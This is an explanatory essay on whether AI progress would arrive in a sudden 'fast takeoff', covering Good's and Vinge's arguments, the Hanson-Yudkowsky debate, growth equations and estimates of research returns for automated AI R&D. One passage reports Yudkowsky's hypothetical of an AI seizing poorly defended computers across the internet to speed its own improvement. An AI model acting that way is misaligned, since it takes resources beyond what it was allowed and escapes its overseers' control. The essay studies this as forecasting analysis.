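# Fast takeoff: whether most AI progress would come in a sudden burst, and how to judge how far away it is

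## What a takeoff is and which point counts as the singularity

A takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human-level ability at AI research and development (R&D) to ability far beyond human level. AI R&D is the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. It differs from other work that AI might take over because a system that is good at it can help build its successor, which can help more, so progress may feed on itself. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use "intelligence explosion" for an AI-driven acceleration that packs years of advances into months or less.

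People have argued about this possibility for sixty years, often at cross purposes, because the same few words can refer to quite different events.

### Good's argument and Vinge's singularity

The statistician I. J. Good made the original argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design even better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people need to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it.

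B. V. Bowden said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with human intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. In response, Good thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build such a machine could get ultraintelligence for double the cost. He was guessing how close the two levels are, and much of the later dispute over takeoff depends on the same guess.

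Good thought such a machine would probably exist before the end of the twentieth century. The date was wrong, but his argument does not depend on it. The more serious gap in the argument is that a machine able to design a better one might make it only slightly better, or take a long time to do so. If each improvement is smaller or harder than the last, the sequence can continue indefinitely while slowing down. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) reach this conclusion with economic models in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They find that even AI that fully automates its own R&D may not improve explosively if ideas become harder to find or some other input runs short.

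Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularised the word "singularity" for the event. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) described the creation of greater-than-human intelligence as a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". John von Neumann had already spoken of an approaching singularity in the 1950s, but Vinge took him to mean ordinary technical progress at an ever faster pace. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity. He thought it might come from computers, networks, close links between people and machines, or biology, and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. That period has not ended as of the end of 2026. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, observes that people now often use the word for Good's intelligence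 explosion.

A mathematical singularity, by contrast, is a time at which the curve in a model rises without limit, so that the quantity passes every finite level before that date. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is not sure that anyone in the field expects this to happen to a real AI system. Researchers who use such models typically expect them to stop matching reality before that time, and care about the period over which they fit. Vinge's singularity does not require a mathematical one, because AI could surpass every human expert along a curve that has no vertical asymptote. A model with an asymptote also doesn't guarantee Vinge's singularity, since the model might stop fitting before AI had got very far.

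"Intelligence explosion" is ambiguous in the same way. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for ability that goes to infinity in finite time, whereas Chan and colleagues use it for years of progress made in months. Only the second could happen, and it is the sense that matters for anyone trying to prepare.

### How AI progress is made

Developers improve AI with four main inputs. Compute is the computing hardware, or the amount of calculation, that they use to train AI systems, run them and experiment on them. Algorithms are the methods of training and running a system, and they determine how much ability a given amount of compute produces. Data includes text, worked examples and practice tasks. Human researchers find better algorithms and data, mostly by having ideas and testing them on the available compute.

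Better algorithms can greatly improve AI without new hardware. According to Cunningham and colleagues, algorithmic progress between 2019 and 2026 made it 700 times faster to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Researchers usually use "software progress" to mean improvements in algorithms, data, code and the tools around a model. In *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, the text of a September 2023 talk, Davidson (2024) guessed that software had driven about half of AI progress over the previous five years.

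AI could feed back into its own development through software or through hardware, but the delays differ a lot. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) separates three loops:

- In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms and data. The main delay is the training of a new leading model, about three months, and further training of an existing model takes much less.
- In the chip-technology loop, AI designs better chips. Manufacturers must then fit the new technology into their factories and print a stock of chips, which takes many months.
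- In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build more chips. That needs new factories, which take years.

Software is also likely to be the first of these that AI takes over. The work is entirely digital, and AI companies have direct access to their own workflows and can generate the data for automating them. Chip design relies more on physical experiments and on knowledge that specialists at other firms pass from master to apprentice. This is why most recent analysis concerns a software intelligence explosion, in which all the progress comes from better algorithms, data and code while the stock of compute stays roughly fixed. Forethought argues that if the software loop were too weak on its own, software and chips together could still produce an explosion, though a less sudden one.

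### Three points that people run together

"Recursive self-improvement", a common name for this, has become almost useless as a technical term. A note from the evaluation group METR (2026) lists the ways writers use it. Some apply it to any feedback from AI to AI development, some only to feedback strong enough for faster-than-exponential growth, and some only to AI that improves with no human help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, for instance, uses "full" recursive self-improvement to mean that systems can build their own successors. It is clearer to ask about three separate points.

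Self-sustaining acceleration is progress that keeps speeding up even without more human researchers or compute. It could begin while people still do part of the work. A rough calibration by Cunningham and colleagues in September 2026 suggested that the feedback was still too weak for this but getting stronger.

Full automation is the point at which AI can do every task in AI R&D without human help, even if companies keep people on because of regulation or habit. Full automation would probably cause a burst of progress, since AI systems are fast and easy to copy, but progress wouldn't necessarily keep accelerating. It could jump to several times its old pace and then slow as the easier discoveries ran out.

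Vinge had in mind the point at which AI is far beyond human experts. Human researchers could in principle get there at an ordinary pace, without an explosion. Faster progress also does not guarantee that AI will reach that point. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the wider economy. A feedback loop that relied only on the narrow abilities could make AI better and better at speeding up training code without making it a much better doctor or manager.

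When people ask how far away the singularity is, they mean the time until AI is far beyond human experts. That time is the wait until AI matches human researchers across AI R&D, plus the length of the takeoff. Many forecasts give a date only for full automation, which covers roughly the first part. If the takeoff lasts a few months, the two dates are nearly the same. But if one person expects a takeoff of a few months and another expects ten years, they can agree on the date of full automation and still be about a decade apart on the singularity.

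### Fast or slow, sudden or continuous

According to the research group AI Impacts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. AI Impacts interprets "takeoff" here as something like AI going from a small source of influence in the world to an overwhelming one, and says the criteria for whether this has happened are generally ambiguous.

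The best-known dispute began in 2008 between Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and the economist Robin Hanson. MIRI later published it as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes Yudkowsky as expecting a "fast, local increase in capability". "Fast" meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades. "Local" meant that one AI would pull away from everything around it, starting perhaps as "a brain in a box in a basement". Hanson doubted both parts. According to *Tracing the steps*, in 2011 he framed the question as whether a small nucleus would end up controlling all resources or civilisation as a whole would take part. Speed and concentration are separate questions, because a takeoff of a few weeks could in principle involve several companies.

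In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who argued for a gradual takeoff, proposed a testable definition. In a slow takeoff, world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, far above anything the world economy has sustained. If output doubled between the start of 2030 and the end of 2033, then doubled again during 2034, the economy would have quadrupled in five years and the takeoff would still count as slow. Even so, Christiano gave a fast takeoff a chance of about one in three, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

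World economic growth has mostly been gradual by this standard. AI Impacts looked for times when world output doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC, and most likely another between 10,000 and 4000 BC. But estimates of output that far back are very crude, and every economy in the record relied on human researchers, so I would not treat this history as strong evidence either way.

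Another gradual forecast shows that a "slow" takeoff can still be fast. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, Davidson's 2023 model has AI going from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, by economic value, to all of them in about three years. Significantly superhuman AI follows within another year. The blog compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep for anyone to want to ski down. A gradual takeoff also brings large changes earlier than a sudden one that reaches the same ability on the same day, because AI is more capable on every day before then.

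A takeoff is sudden rather than continuous if AI skips the intermediate levels of ability, which is a separate question from how fast or slow the takeoff is. A sudden takeoff might happen because one insight turns a weak system into a strong one. People who expect this often cite human evolution, because chimpanzees and early humans seem to differ only modestly, yet only humans went to the moon. Gradualists reply that evolution never selected chimpanzees for science, while AI developers train their systems for useful work at every stage, so a slightly worse system should already do the job only slightly less well. The main disagreement is over whether AI that falls just short of human researchers is nearly as useful as they are or hardly useful at all.

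Christiano's definition also measures AI's effect on the world, which may lag well behind its ability. Suppose AI took five years to go from human level at AI R&D to far beyond it, but companies barely used it outside the laboratory until the end. Output might then jump without a four-year doubling first, and the takeoff would count as fast even though AI's ability had grown over years. Chan and colleagues give reasons to expect some lag even with superhuman AI, including slow experiments, supply chains for specialised materials, and regulation.

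### The modern argument, premise by premise

Good's argument moved from a capable machine to an explosion in a single step. The modern version, which draws on the mechanism and the frictions that Chan and colleagues describe, needs five premises:

1. AI takes over AI R&D, doing all or nearly all of the work.
2. This adds research labour, far more than developers could hire.
3. The extra labour overcomes diminishing returns, so that progress speeds up even as ideas become harder to find.
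4. No other input blocks the process, whether compute, data, tasks that AI does poorly, or steps that take a fixed amount of time.
5. The process runs far before it stops.

If all five hold, years of AI progress arrive in months or less and leave AI far beyond human experts.

The second premise is the easiest to quantify. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. In tests on AI R&D tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, a human working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million. This estimate assumes that AI at the level of a human expert needs no more computing power to run than today's systems. It also measures hours of work rather than good ideas, so it supports the second premise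 but doesn't settle the third.

Critics also dispute the first premise. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that recent gains are concentrated in tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as code, and need not extend to the other abilities research requires. On the fourth premise, METR lists several possible bottlenecks in its note, finds no overwhelming evidence for any of them, and concludes that it cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. This is a reason to take the argument seriously, but it is far from showing that the premise is true.

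The fifth premise deserves more attention than it gets. Physical limits must eventually stop the process, and if the acceleration ended after a modest improvement, it would be an impressive event in the history of computing but not Vinge's singularity.

Because the argument needs all five premises, moderate doubts about each one compound. Someone who gave each premise an 80 per cent chance, granting those before it, should give the conclusion about 33 per cent. At 90 per cent each, the conclusion gets about 59 per cent. These figures are not forecasts, and they cover only this route. Partial automation might be enough for acceleration, and progress in chips might continue it if software stalled. The strongest version of the fast-takeoff view goes beyond the five premises and claims that nearly all of the progress would come at the very end. That requires the pace to keep multiplying, rather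 than merely rise, until shortly before the process stops.

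## Whether most of the progress would come at the very end

The strongest version of the fast-takeoff view is that most of the progress between some starting date, such as today, and the end of takeoff happens in a tiny share of that time, right at the end. If the whole period lasted ten years, AI might look unremarkable for nine years and eleven months, then make most of the progress in the last month.

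Few people have said outright that most of the progress would come at the very end. The plainest statement is an unnamed reader's comment under *What I Think, If Not Why*, a post by Eliezer Yudkowsky from his debate with Robin Hanson. Hanson had pointed out that if an intelligence explosion took two years and people could see the AI after one, the world might have a year to destroy it. The reader answered that an AI with a rising growth rate is "going to spend most of its ascent looking a bit ELIZA", like the crude chatbot of the 1960s, so almost no time would remain once it looked impressive.

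Among named writers, Yudkowsky comes closest to the view that most of the progress would come at the very end. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) attributes chiefly to him the scenario in which an AI goes from "unimpressive" to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months. In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that once AI works on its own design, progress should either "peter out rapidly" or "go FOOM", because a gradual path between the two would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. One reader called this a false dichotomy, arguing that a feedback loop can have any strength and that no line separates slow from fast.

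Part of Yudkowsky's case rests on sudden jumps. For example, an AI that needed fifty years to make its planned improvements might take over poorly defended computers across the internet and immediately speed up. The rest of his case doesn't depend on jumps, because even when growth is smooth, most of it can come at the end.

### The growth equation

Most of the mathematics comes from one equation. Let A be some measure of how capable AI is. Its rate of increase is

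dA/dt = kA^p

where k sets the overall pace and p is the growth exponent, which gives the strength of the feedback from better AI to faster improvement. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, kA^(p−1). Each time A doubles, the growth rate multiplies by 2^(p−1), so the next doubling takes 1/2^(p−1) as long as the last one.

- If p is below 1, every doubling takes longer than the one before. At p = 0, A rises in a straight line, and at p = ½ it rises with the square of time. Progress continues for ever but slows in percentage terms.
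- If p equals 1, every doubling takes the same time, and growth is exponential.
- If p is above 1, every doubling is shorter than the last by a fixed ratio. Infinitely many doublings then fit into a finite time. The curve is a hyperbola, A(t) = A₀/(1 − t/t*)^(1/(p−1)), where A₀ is the starting level and t* is the date of the vertical asymptote.

Any exponent above 1 produces a singularity, though the roboticist Hans Moravec was surprised that an exponent of 2 was enough. *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec 2003) shows this by writing the exponent as (n+1)/n. If A starts at 1 and initially grows at a continuously compounded rate of 100 per cent a year, the singularity comes after n years, which is one year for an exponent of 2 and a hundred years for 1.01.

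In the second case, with an exponent p of 1.01, A passes a million after 12.9 years, against 13.8 years for a plain exponential. The curve has an asymptote, but for a millionfold rise it is almost indistinguishable from exponential growth. So showing that p exceeds 1 is not enough to support the strong claim, which requires p to be well above 1 or the rise to be enormous.

### Solomonoff's shrinking doublings

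*The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) gives an early example of the hyperbola, which Ord simplifies. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years and AI takes over the research that keeps this going. Each doubling makes the digital researchers twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. The doublings take two years, one year, half a year and so on, so infinitely many fit into four years.

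After three of the model's four years, speed has only quadrupled. The twentieth doubling, which brings the total gain to about a millionfold, comes two minutes before the end, and doublings eleven through twenty together take about a day and a half. Chip factories could not work at that rate, so the model must fail well before its last day.

Solomonoff's own, more careful model had two equations, one for the size of a partly artificial community of computer scientists and one for the computing power that a dollar buys. The community grows with spending multiplied by computing power per dollar, and computing power per dollar improves at a rate proportional to the size of the community. With the human community alone, computing power per dollar doubles every four years. Solomonoff calculated that the model would reach infinity in 4.62 years if a year's budget could at first buy machines equal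 to the whole human community, in 11.11 years if it could buy a tenth of that, and in 21.51 years if it could buy a hundredth.

Under Solomonoff's equations, most of the growth in the middle case comes near the end. The community takes more than five years to double, reaches ten times its original size a little over a year before the end, and reaches a hundred times about six weeks before. The equations then go to infinity, but Solomonoff did not forecast that, and wrote that such infinities usually mean the equations are breaking down. The paper predicted growth by a factor of at least 100 over the 11 years.

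Yudkowsky used the four-year version in a 1996 message to the Extropians mailing list, concluding that computer power "goes to infinity four years after" computer researchers reach human equivalence. Hanson (1996) replied that computer power is not the same as smartness. He had also warned that getting smarter might become harder so quickly that smarter beings would take longer over each step, which means p below 1 in the equation. Yudkowsky (1998) later called the doubling story an illustration and "not a technical argument", since nothing justified continuing the doublings forever. He still expected the singularity between one hour and one year after the first AI with greater than human scientific ability, but for other reasons, including nanotechnology and gains in intelligence rather than speed.

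### A rise from 1 to 1,000,000

How much of the progress comes at the end depends on the shape of the curve, the scale used to measure progress, and where the process stops. Suppose A rises from 1 to 1,000,000 over ten years, which is about twenty doublings.

On an exponential curve, A reaches 1,000 after five of the ten years, which is only 0.1 per cent of the total rise. It has made 25 per cent of the rise after nine years, and half of the rise comes in the last six months. The growth rate is constant throughout. Money earning compound interest at a fixed rate would follow the same pattern if it grew a millionfold.

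The hyperbola 1/(1 − t/t*), which has an exponent of 2, puts far more of the rise at the very end. After nine years, A has only reached 10. Five weeks before the end, when 99 per cent of the time has passed, A has reached 100 and completed 0.01 per cent of its rise. The last half of the rise takes about five minutes.

Progress looks less concentrated at the end when it is counted in doublings instead of units. The exponential's doublings are spread evenly over the ten years. The hyperbola completes a third of its doublings in the first 99 per cent of the time, but half of them still fall in the last 0.1 per cent, which is under four days. An exponential therefore supports the strong claim only when progress is measured in absolute units, while this hyperbola supports it on either measure.

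Exponents between these cases give intermediate results. In the table below, the first doubling always takes one year and A doubles twenty times. The last doubling accounts for half of A's rise in absolute units.

| Growth exponent p | Time for the whole rise | Length of the last doubling | Share of the time taken by the last ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 42 years | 3.7 years | 67% |
| 1 | 20 years | 1 year | 50% |
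| 1.1 | 11 years | 3 months | 33% |
| 1.5 | 3.4 years | 12 hours | 3% |
| 2 | 2 years | 1 minute | 0.1% |

The reader who objected to Yudkowsky's dichotomy was right that nothing special happens at an exponent of 1, at least over a finite rise. In the table, exponents of 0.9 and 1.1 both produce a millionfold rise over a decade or more, with plenty of warning. Growth that stays exactly exponential forever does need an exponent of exactly 1, and it would be a strange coincidence if AI research had one, but people don't need exact exponential growth to keep up.

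The stopping point matters just as much. If improvement on the exponent-2 hyperbola ended after a tenfold gain, and the takeoff still lasted ten years, the last half of the rise would take about eleven months rather than five minutes. The strong claim therefore assumes a very large total gain as well as strong feedback.

The starting point is also a matter of choice, so two people who agree on the whole curve could still report takeoffs of very different lengths. The hyperbola has no bend to mark where takeoff begins. Its rise from 1,000 to 1,000,000 has the same shape as its rise from 1 to 1,000, but takes a thousandth of the time. According to Astral Codex Ten, a takeoff of the kind Yudkowsky expects could last anywhere from a few hours to a few years, depending on where measurement starts.

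Even if AI progress follows a hyperbola, takeoff could still be slow by Christiano's test, in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles within one. *Hyperbolic takeoff*, an essay on the forecasting site Metaculus, used an exponent of about 1.5, taken from a fit to the history of world output. With inputs from 2021, and with all of world output going into AI from the day human-level AI arrived, the model reached its singularity eight months later. When AI instead took over work gradually, the simulated economy typically grew by 30 to 70 per cent in the year before the singularity. The essay gave Christiano's slow takeoff a 50 per cent chance. Its inputs are out of date, but partial automation can still bring large effects before the steep part of the curve.

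### Faster than exponential, without an asymptote

If A increases at a rate of kA^p, any growth faster than exponential has an asymptote. Ord shows that this results from the choice of equation and is not true in general. Suppose the rate is instead any positive function f(A). The time needed to gain a small amount dA is then dA/f(A), and adding up these times over the whole climb gives the time to infinity. The curve has an asymptote only if this total is finite. Otherwise, A can still outgrow every exponential without becoming infinite at any finite time.

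The simplest example is dA/dt = A log A. The logarithm of A grows exponentially, so A squares itself in equal intervals of time. Starting from 2, it goes to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. Eight of the fifteen doublings happen in the last of those four intervals, but A remains finite at every date. This equation could hold if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution grew with the logarithm of their number, because they learn a little from each other's work.

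Ray Kurzweil, the writer who did the most to popularise the singularity after Vinge, preferred this form for the same reason. Ord quotes Kurzweil as finding it hard to explain how anyone could get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world". Kurzweil therefore rejected a singularity in the mathematical sense.

Ord concedes that equations of this sort fall in a narrow range between exponential and hyperbolic growth, and that AI could fall outside it if ideas get modestly harder to find. The range is much wider if the model includes a minimum time for each round of improvement, as a later section discusses.

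A takeoff can also be fast with progress spread evenly over time. If AI made research ten times faster and the pace then stayed constant, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress at the earlier rate. Ord considers even this steady pace dangerous.

### The choice of scale

All of this assumes that A has a natural scale, but nobody has agreed on one for intelligence. In many recent models, A measures computational efficiency instead, meaning how much AI labour a given stock of computing hardware can supply. A millionfold gain in efficiency would provide a million times as many researchers of the same quality, not researchers a million times as clever.

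Chess ratings show how much the scale matters. The Elo rating system assumes that every player has a strength, and that the odds of one player beating another equal the ratio of their strengths. A player's Elo rating is the logarithm of that strength, scaled so that 400 points mean a tenfold change in the odds. Chess programs have improved along a roughly straight line in Elo, which means, as Ord points out, that their odds against a fixed opponent have improved exponentially. Some writers conclude from the same Elo trend that progress in chess has been merely linear.

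A program that gains 240 Elo points a year for ten years rises in strength from 1 to 1,000,000, exactly like the exponential above. The tenth year brings a tenth of the progress on the Elo scale but three quarters of it on the strength scale, even though the games are the same. The claim that most progress comes at the end therefore has no definite meaning without a stated scale.

Whether growth has an asymptote is less sensitive to this choice. If a quantity passes every finite level before some date, so does its logarithm. An earlier model in Moravec (1999), *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, illustrates this by making computer speed an exponential function of "world knowledge". While people produce knowledge at a steady pace, speed doubles at regular intervals. Once computers produce the knowledge, at a rate proportional to their speed, speed follows the exponent-2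 hyperbola and knowledge follows its logarithm. Knowledge climbs far less steeply, but both reach infinity at the same time.

Some pairs of measures do not move together in this way. Ord borrows from physics the concept of a coordinate singularity, an infinity that arises only from the way one measures. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained an infinity at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that it was an artefact of the coordinates.

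For AI, the corresponding example is the average time between failures. Suppose a system fails on 10 per cent of its tasks and the failure rate falls by one percentage point a month. Reliability rises in a straight line from 90 to 100 per cent over ten months, while the average number of tasks per failure rises from 10 at the start to 100 after nine months and 1,000 three days before the end, then goes to infinity. This is the same hyperbola as before, but here it could continue all the way to its asymptote, because the only change on that day would be that the system stops making mistakes on tasks of that kind.

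Ord thinks METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete at a given success rate, behaves somewhat like this. If it went to infinity, the AI would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer task METR tests, however long they took. But the AI might still learn inefficiently from experience or lack creativity, and another system might solve much harder problems with less computing power. Explosive growth in time horizons is therefore weak evidence of explosive growth in general ability.

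Efficiency could also rise enormously while AI stayed below human level in some fields, because even unlimited computing power might not make AI good at work that nobody can score cleanly.

### Why a local measurement cannot settle it

Measuring AI's growth rate for a while and finding that it rises is not enough to tell which curve AI is on. In an example from Ord, some key measure of AI, A, grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third. If A follows the equation dA/dt = kA^p, the rising growth rate means that p is above 1 and an asymptote is coming. But if the growth rate simply keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, A grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is faster than any exponential but has no asymptote.

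An analyst who fitted the standard equation to this curve would make a badly wrong forecast. The exponent that best describes the curve at month t is 1 + 10/t². At month 3 it is about 2.1, and extrapolating from there predicts that A will become infinite three months later. At month 6, A is about six times its starting level and growing at 60 per cent a month, and the measured exponent has fallen to about 1.3. A never becomes infinite, even though the exponent always stays above 1.

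Feedback could also be weak over the measured range and become strong later. Whether a curve has an asymptote depends on f(A) over the entire climb, so measurements over part of it can't prove or exclude one without an assumption about the rest. Ord still counts a measured exponent above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as some evidence against. Whether the exponent is rising or falling is also informative, as the example shows.

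Around 1960 Heinz von Foerster found a hyperbolic equation that matched world population almost perfectly from the Stone Age to his own day, according to the Slate Star Codex essay *1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled*. More people produced more technology, which supported more people. But at about the time of his discovery, population doubling times stopped shrinking. Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* finds that a standard model of economic growth may no longer predict hyperbolic growth when one key parameter is updated with more recent data. AI may not follow the same course, since the number of AI researchers does not depend on birth rates, but the population case shows that a pattern that has held for thousands of years can end within a generation.

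Measurement error makes matters worse near the boundary. Suppose researchers estimated the growth exponent at 1.05, plus or minus 0.2, which would be precise for this field. If the first doubling took a year, a millionfold rise would take 64 years at the low end of that range and six years at the high end.

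## Whether ideas get harder to find faster than AI adds researchers

The third premise of the modern argument is that the research labour AI adds will outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Most of the numerical evidence for this premise comes from fitting a standard economic equation to past data.

### The condition for acceleration

The economist Charles Jones introduced the equation in 1995 to explain productivity growth. Chan and colleagues write it for AI as

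dA/dt = A^(1−β)E^λ

where A is the quality of AI software, most easily thought of as efficiency, and E is the amount of research labour. This version ignores any shortage of compute or data.

The exponent λ describes how the pace of progress scales with research labour. Doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace by 2^λ. Economists usually take λ to be at most 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work and some steps have to wait for others. If λ is ½, doubling the pace takes four times as many researchers.

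The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each doubling of A makes the next percentage gain 2^β times as hard. If β is 0, a researcher always adds the same percentage to A. If β is 1, a researcher always adds the same absolute amount, which is a smaller percentage of A as A grows.

As long as people do the research, E depends on hiring. After full automation, AI systems do it, and doubling their efficiency doubles the number that can run on the same compute. So E = kA for some constant k, and the equation becomes

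dA/dt = cA^(1+λ−β)

where c = k^λ. This is the growth equation from the previous section, with an exponent p of 1 + λ − β. Progress speeds up only if p is above 1, which means that λ must be greater than β. Researchers usually write the condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to research effort.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates the condition with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month. The first two papers double efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 3 months and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each takes only one and a half times as many, the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5 months, and keep getting shorter, so that efficiency in the model reaches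 infinity after eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates if the number of papers needed grows by less than a factor of two each time, because the number of researchers doubles. With λ equal to 1, r is 0.63 in the first case and 1.7 in the second.

An r below 1 still allows a burst of progress. In another of Forethought's examples, r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. Each later doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last, but software improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. If r is 3 instead, each doubling takes 63 per cent as long as the last, and growth in the model becomes infinite in under twelve weeks.

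### Evidence from the wider economy

Researchers can estimate r before full automation, because the same equation should describe research by people. If A grows at a steady percentage rate, the growing difficulty of ideas must exactly cancel the growth in labour. That requires λ times the growth rate of E to equal β times the growth rate of A, so

r = λ/β = (growth rate of A) / (growth rate of E).

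If software efficiency has grown faster than the research effort behind it, r is above 1.

Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues made the best-known measurements of this kind in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They found that keeping up the same rate of progress took more and more research in fields including computer hardware, agriculture and drug development. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) reports that productivity across the United States economy grew by 1.41 per cent a year from 1948 to 2014, while research input grew by 5.15 per cent. Dividing productivity growth by research growth gives an r of about 0.27.

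Bloom's own central estimate was 0.32, from a β of 3.1 with λ set to 1. With that β, each doubling of productivity makes the next percentage gain almost nine times as hard. If AI research followed the same pattern, each doubling after full automation would take more than four times as long as the one before, and the takeoff would stall almost at once.

But r varies widely between fields, and it can be well above 1 even where ideas are getting harder to find. For computing hardware, Forethought cites an earlier estimate by Davidson of about 7, meaning the cost of computing power halved seven times for each doubling of cumulative research spending. For the chips used in AI, the estimate was about 5. Both may be too high, and they count spending on equipment as well as on people. Still, the low value for the whole economy is weak evidence about AI software, so r for software needs to be measured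 separately.

Erdil and colleagues also found a weakness in the economy-wide figure that affects the AI estimates. Productivity and research input both grew almost exponentially, with a correlation of 0.974. When two series move together this closely, researchers can estimate the ratio of λ to β but can learn very little about either one separately. For estimating them separately, the 67 years of data were worth only about three independent observations. Erdil and colleagues could not rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that extra research had no effect on productivity. The estimate of r is therefore reliable only for someone who already believes, on other grounds, that research input drives productivity.

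### Estimates for AI research

Most recent work relies on estimates from Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They studied computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. They measured research output using existing estimates of how fast each field had cut the compute needed to train a system to a given level of performance, and research input by the number of papers published in the field each year. They started with deliberately vague assumptions about λ and β, then updated them on this data.

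The central estimates of r ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, and the highest was for language models. The 90 per cent interval for language models was 1.069 to 3.212, entirely above 1. The intervals for the other two fields were 0.727 to 2.094 and 0.380 to 2.708, so both included values below 1, at which progress would fizzle.

Ho and Whitfill also estimated r by measuring research input with OpenAI's growth from 2022 to 2025 instead of counting papers. The company's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. They gave compute two thirds of the weight and staff one third, based on how OpenAI divided its research budget, so combined research input grew about 3.2-fold a year. Training efficiency for language models grew about threefold a year over the same period. These figures give an r of about 0.96, compared with the 1.9 they got for language models by counting papers.

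Forethought looked at a wider set of fields, mostly using analyses by the research group Epoch AI. The central estimate of r for image recognition was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. The other estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of optimisation), 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. A very rough comparison for algorithms in general gave about 4, because efficiency improved by 28 per cent a year while the number of programmers and computer-science graduates grew by about 7 per cent.

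Computer chess has much better output data than the AI fields. Elo ratings show how strong programs were at each date, whereas the AI fields have only an average rate of improvement. Chess is the best-measured field and its value is below 1, which is a reason for some caution about the higher figures, although chess programs are a poor stand-in for language models.

Forethought then adjusted for what these estimates leave out. Counting better prompting, tools and further training, along with gains in ability rather than efficiency, raised its best guess for r to between 1 and 4. Holding hardware fixed, as a software intelligence explosion requires, lowered it to between 0.5 and 2. That range runs from half the threshold to twice the threshold, so the estimate leaves the third premise close to even odds. Eth and Davidson nonetheless considered a software intelligence explosion "at least decently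 likely", and pointed out that hardware would probably keep growing in reality, which makes acceleration easier.

### Seventeen months to a tenfold pace

Chan and colleagues used Ho and Whitfill's estimates to work out a timetable. Averaging across the three fields gave a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, a difference of 0.39. Each doubling of A therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before.

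To become ten times as fast, the growth rate has to double about 3.3 times. Since each doubling of A contributes 0.39 of a doubling to the growth rate, A has to double about 8.5 times. Chan and colleagues rounded this up to nine. They took the first doubling to last 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements now take to double training efficiency. The nine doublings add up to

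4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

At that point, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The curve then gets much steeper, because the growth rate on a hyperbola is inversely proportional to the time left before the asymptote. The pace therefore always reaches ten times today's when nine tenths of the time between now and the asymptote has passed. Here the asymptote is about two months later, although the model would stop fitting before then.

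The 17 months are counted from full automation, and the calculation assumes that AI progress is running at today's pace at that point. It leaves out any initial jump from the arrival of millions of AI researchers, which Forethought guesses could cut the doubling time to a month or two. If the first doubling took one month and the exponents stayed the same, progress would become a further ten times faster in under four months.

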